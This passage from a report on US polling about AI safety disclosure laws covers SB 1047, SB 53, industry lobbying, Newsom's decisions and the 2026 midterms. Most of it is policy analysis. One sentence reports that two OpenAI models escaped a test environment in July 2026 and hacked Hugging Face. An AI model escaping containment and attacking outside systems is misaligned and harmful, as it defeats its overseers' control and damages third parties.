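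In the other seven questions, support ranged from 59% to 71%. Including an opposing argument did not reliably lower support. Required review had 65% support when the question gave no opposing argument, while compulsory testing had 71% despite a warning about innovation and government control. People may care more about who does the testing than about the opposing arguments. Support was 12 points lower when government experts would test the models than when companies would have to do it themselves. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to support the government tests (56% and 65%), perhaps because Donald Trump was president, but 72% of each party supported tests by companies.

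AIPI's results vary much less than the SB 1047 polls, but AIPI wrote all eight questions and has said its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. It did not test a one-sided hostile question like the Chamber's or ask about disclosure separately. "Transparency rules" appear in the survey only in a list of possible conditions for data centres.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave people much more of the opposing case. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults from opt-in panels read a briefing on AI and then arguments for and against each proposal. One proposal would require companies to tell the government, on request, what data they used to train an AI system and how they obtained it.

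Respondents read arguments against the proposal, and 59% found it convincing that disclosure could lead to leaks of intellectual property. The argument that the government should have to ask a judge before it can inspect a company's programs was convincing to 66%. More respondents found the arguments in favour convincing, with 78% for the argument that training information helps regulators catch problems that tests miss and 80% for the argument that it can expose illegal data collection. In the end, 74% favoured the proposal and 26% opposed it.

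Some of that support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 65% gave the proposal a 6 or higher. Many people also saw merit on both sides, since at least 46% must have found both the point about illegal data collection and the point about judges convincing.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the material. In an earlier survey, in 2024, 72% favoured the proposal. This is useful evidence that a disclosure rule can remain popular after people hear objections. But the rule concerned AI that makes decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, and the information would go to the government. Publishing a frontier developer's safety framework might raise different objections.

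The university later asked a national sample of 2,509 adults about some of its other proposals in short questions without the arguments, and the answers were similar (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground 2026*, 2026). Support for government tests of decision-making AI was 78%, compared with 79% after arguments in 2025. Support for audits was 74%, compared with 78%, and support for labels on deepfakes was 86%, compared with 80%. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the researchers had picked proposals already popular with both parties, so the high figures are unsurprising. But the small differences suggest that balanced arguments do not change many minds on these subjects.

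### Leading questions and thin knowledge

Sceptics argue that AI polls often produce the answers their sponsors want. In *Polling as Propaganda*, the think tank ITIF, which usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, criticises an AI survey by Blue Rose Research. The survey made respondents choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and helping the companies at the expense of jobs. ITIF calls this a false choice, because technology that raises productivity can also raise living standards. It also objects to emotional language about an economy "rigged for the elite" and to a test advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

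The same criticism applies to the Chamber's question and to AIPI's choice between safety measures and no regulation. It is much weaker against the Maryland survey, which drew on papers from ITIF's own Center for Data Innovation for its case against testing. Respondents read that trying to prevent every possible harm would slow innovation and raise prices. Sixty percent found the argument convincing, but 79% then supported compulsory testing.

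A more serious problem is that most people knew little about the bill. Bold Decision found that 87% of likely voters had heard at least "some" about AI, but few people follow the details of a state bill. In AIPI's July poll, 38% did not know how their state legislators should vote on SB 1047, even after reading a description and arguments. AIPI then asked the same people how strict the bill was, without offering "not sure", and 60% called it "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive". Many of them were judging the bill from a single paragraph. People who know so little about a bill have to rely on the pollster's description, which helps explain why the wording made such a difference.

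Deliberative polls are meant to solve this problem by giving people balanced material and time to discuss it before they answer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared the answers of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, who took part in October 2025, with those of control groups. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, so the results provide little evidence about support for disclosure by frontier developers. There appears to be no published deliberative poll on that question.

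## Where do the public and the AI industry differ, and did the polls matter?

Anthropic and OpenAI now both support laws that make AI companies publish their safety plans. The public and the industry now disagree less about disclosure itself than about how much a company may black out, whether government should enforce safety standards before anyone is harmed, and who should be in charge. Polls had little visible influence on Governor Newsom's two decisions, and AI safety rules do not seem to have decided many votes in the November 2026 midterm elections.

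### The lobbies' case against SB 1047

Business lobbies called SB 1047 vague, costly and premature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), accepted that government has a role in regulating AI but argued that the bill would duplicate federal work. It feared the bill would lead to a patchwork of regulations and impose duties that developers of open-source models might find impossible to meet. In that case, it said, small firms would lose tools that help them compete with large ones.

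The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) focused on liability. It argued that the bill would punish developers for failing to foresee every conceivable harmful use of a model, even when someone else had broken the model's safeguards. It also objected to criminal penalties, the emergency shutdown requirement and a new state regulator. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Senator Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI.

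Both chambers objected to what the bill would make companies do and to the consequences for companies that got it wrong, but not to having to publish safety plans.

### Anthropic's amendments, and what voters thought of them

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they rewrote much of it. Anthropic wanted companies that spend more than $100 million on a model to publish a safety framework, but it did not want the state to decide what the framework contained. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its weak framework had contributed to it.

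Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

The AI Policy Institute asked about several of these amendments in its early-August poll of California voters. Legislators adopted some of them later that month, and SB 53 followed Anthropic's proposals even more closely.

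| Issue | Anthropic, July 2024 | AI Policy Institute poll, August 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacking out parts of a published framework | Allow it | 51% against, 25% for | Allowed |
| Enforcement before any harm | Only if a company fails to publish or carry out its framework, lies about it, or creates an imminent risk of catastrophe | 69% for enforcing standards before harm, 17% for liability only afterwards | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework |
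| New state regulator | Remove it | 56% keep, 16% remove | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Direct employees, on breaches of the framework | 69% broad, 17% narrow | Employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | Not reported | 15 days |

The result on redaction is the most relevant to disclosure. Voters opposed redaction by two to one, well beyond the poll's margin of error, but both the final SB 1047 and SB 53 allowed it. Another 24% took neither side, and the institute's press release does not show what reasons for redaction voters heard. Voters might be more willing to allow it if they learned that a full safety plan could help someone steal a model.

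The 69% is harder to interpret. In its press release, the institute described Anthropic's position as holding companies liable only after a catastrophe. That leaves out the three situations in which Anthropic would have let the state act earlier, so the question may have exaggerated the distance between the company and the public. Still, most voters clearly did not want to wait for a disaster.

SB 53 left out liability for catastrophes, although 80% of voters in the August poll supported it. Liability was the part of Anthropic's proposal that would have most affected a company with a weak plan. In a second letter, written after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and listed honesty with the public about safety frameworks first among those benefits. But Anthropic also warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very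 weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 only partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep their published promises, because they still choose what to promise.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for using disclosure requirements where SB 1047 had used "prescriptive technical mandates". The company said the law would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back on disclosure to get ahead. It also asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and safeguards than the bill required.

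### OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz

In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

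The proposal would have weakened public disclosure. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. A company could therefore have satisfied California while keeping much of its plan private.

Transformer also reported that industry opponents of SB 53 complained, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The first two complaints are about disclosure itself, so the industry did not fully accept it. Around the same time, Meta launched a super PAC, a campaign fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed another, called Leading the Future. Both funds opposed AI regulation. Meta was also the main frontier developer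 that had not signed the European code. Google had signed it and already had a voluntary safety framework.

OpenAI changed its position after two of its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August it said that SB 53 should go further and require companies to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September it endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments (Nair, 2026).

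Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the same precautions. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025 when it argued for fewer state requirements, saying that young firms often could not absorb the compliance costs that large firms could.

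OpenAI's president, alongside Andreessen Horowitz, has continued to fund the campaign for a national law that would override state rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if its real aim is to help write the rules, wherever they are written.

The campaign for a federal override of state AI laws has gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, claims that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

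The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is the proposal that matters most for disclosure laws. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter laws, which is much less than the trade groups wanted.

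### Who should be in charge?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which the companies preferred to new federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to examine the auditor's reports.

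An outside audit is more than SB 53 requires. But the reports would go to the board, and neither the Associated Press nor Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions any promise to publish them. Duball also reports that the signatories announced no means of enforcement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and according to its text, legislators might later turn the steps into law.

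Quinnipiac University published a poll the next day in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, before the signing, so the poll did not measure opinion of the accord, but it does suggest that many people would be reluctant to rely on one. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% put safety before innovation, and a large majority wanted to require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development. But 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, which is one of the industry's main arguments, and the published results do not show which goal people would give up first.

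Many Americans are also suspicious when AI companies ask for regulation. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. The most popular answer included an explanation that companies shape regulations to favour established firms, which is similar to Kimura's criticism of OpenAI two months later. This explanation may have led some respondents with no view of their own to choose that answer.

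In the same survey, 49% wanted government to have the final say when it disagrees with companies about safety, and 16% wanted the companies to have it. An August poll by Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, had a similar result. Only 18% of 1,000 adults wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, though 29% of daily AI users did.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters favoured careful development of AI, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement on who should regulate it. The 2024 polls on SB 1047 found a preference for federal rules, which gives the industry some support for a national standard, but not for cancelling state laws without a federal law to replace them.

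The public and AI companies both accept published safety plans in principle. They disagree mostly about enforcement, because the public wants someone other than the companies to check the plans. The main exception is redaction, where they disagree about disclosure itself.

### Do technology workers agree with their employers?

The AI Policy Institute claimed in July 2024 that the industry's own workers supported SB 1047. Its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64% of technology workers supported the bill and 17% opposed it, compared with 58% support among everyone else.

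The institute did not say how many technology workers it had interviewed, but the detailed tables, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, allow an estimate. The proposed state regulator had the support of 71% of technology workers, 51% of other respondents and 53% of the whole sample. For those figures to fit together, technology workers' share of the weighted sample must have been about

(53 − 51) / (71 − 51) = 10%

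If technology workers made up a tenth of the sample, there would be about 100 of them, equivalent to about 35 people in a true random sample, given the institute's own margin of error. The margin of error for technology workers alone would then be 98 / √35, or about 17 points. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

Supporters probably outnumbered opponents, because a 47-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the poll cannot show that technology workers were more supportive than other Californians. The technology worker category also includes anyone in the industry, most of whom do not build frontier models.

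The press release also appears to contain a mistake. It reports that 73% of voters and 70% of technology workers supported compulsory testing for catastrophic harm, but in the tables those figures are for emergency shutdown. Support for testing was 67% and 60%, respectively.

### Newsom's two decisions

Newsom vetoed a bill that had majority support in every published poll except the California Chamber's. A year later he signed a bill that no published poll had covered. He did not mention public opinion in his official message on either bill.

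In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and said that companies must adopt safety protocols. But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He also said it ignored how people would use a model, applying strict standards to basic functions regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

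Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, said that SB 53 built on the expert report he had requested and balanced innovation with public safety. He presented it as a model for the country, which had no national standards. He also welcomed a provision that lets companies meet the incident-reporting requirement through federal rules. This provision gave OpenAI a small part of what it had asked for.

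These reasons do not fully explain why he treated the two bills differently, because SB 53 also focuses on the largest models and does not distinguish between risky and harmless uses. The more important difference is that SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and the companies fought it less openly.

Transformer attributes Newsom's 2024 veto to industry pressure, and quotes Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, as saying that Newsom needs the technology industry's money. Both are outsiders' judgements of his motives. The article, published before Newsom signed SB 53, also suggests that Democratic voters' distrust of AI companies gave him a reason to sign it, especially if he ran for president.

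Polls may have had an effect that does not appear in the messages, for example by making it harder for Newsom to veto SB 1047 and then do nothing. But they are a poor explanation for his return to stricter rules in September 2026, because most Californians already supported safety tests and emergency shutdown in 2024, whereas the hacking of Hugging Face was new.

### Would voters reward a politician for supporting safety rules?

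The AI Policy Institute argues that large majorities for regulation give politicians an incentive to support it. Its July 2024 poll is only modest evidence for this. According to the toplines that the Future of Life Institute published, 38% of Californians said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who had supported SB 1047, and 16% said less likely. But 47% of respondents overall, and 56% of independents, said it would make no difference.

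Even the 38% is probably too high as a forecast. Respondents had just answered twelve questions about SB 1047, so they were thinking about the bill far more than they would be when voting. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in the accompanying press release that AI mattered less to voters than other issues.

AI had become much more prominent by the 2026 midterms. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules for the industry, argued that campaigns would not have paid for these messages without testing them first. That is a reasonable argument about what campaigns believed, but the group published its count before the election, so the count cannot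 show that the ads won votes.

Most of the advertisements were also about other subjects. The most common theme linked technology companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but Tech Oversight does not list publishing safety plans among the themes.

After the 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave AI a larger role, reporting that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. Both accounts point to data centres, which people associate with higher electricity bills and can see being built near their homes.

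Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign funds lost their elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. This is weak evidence that voters punished opposition to AI rules, because Republicans lost heavily almost everywhere. It does show that the industry's money was not enough to save most of them in a bad year for their party.

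Dean Ball, the critic who helped write the last SB 1047 poll, doubted in 2025 that the average American would trust AI companies more if they had to disclose biological risks. His doubt is compatible with polls in which almost nine in ten people support disclosure, since people can approve of a rule without caring much about it. The election may still bring such rules closer. Hashim expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to make strong AI legislation much more likely, even though most of their voters chose them for other reasons.
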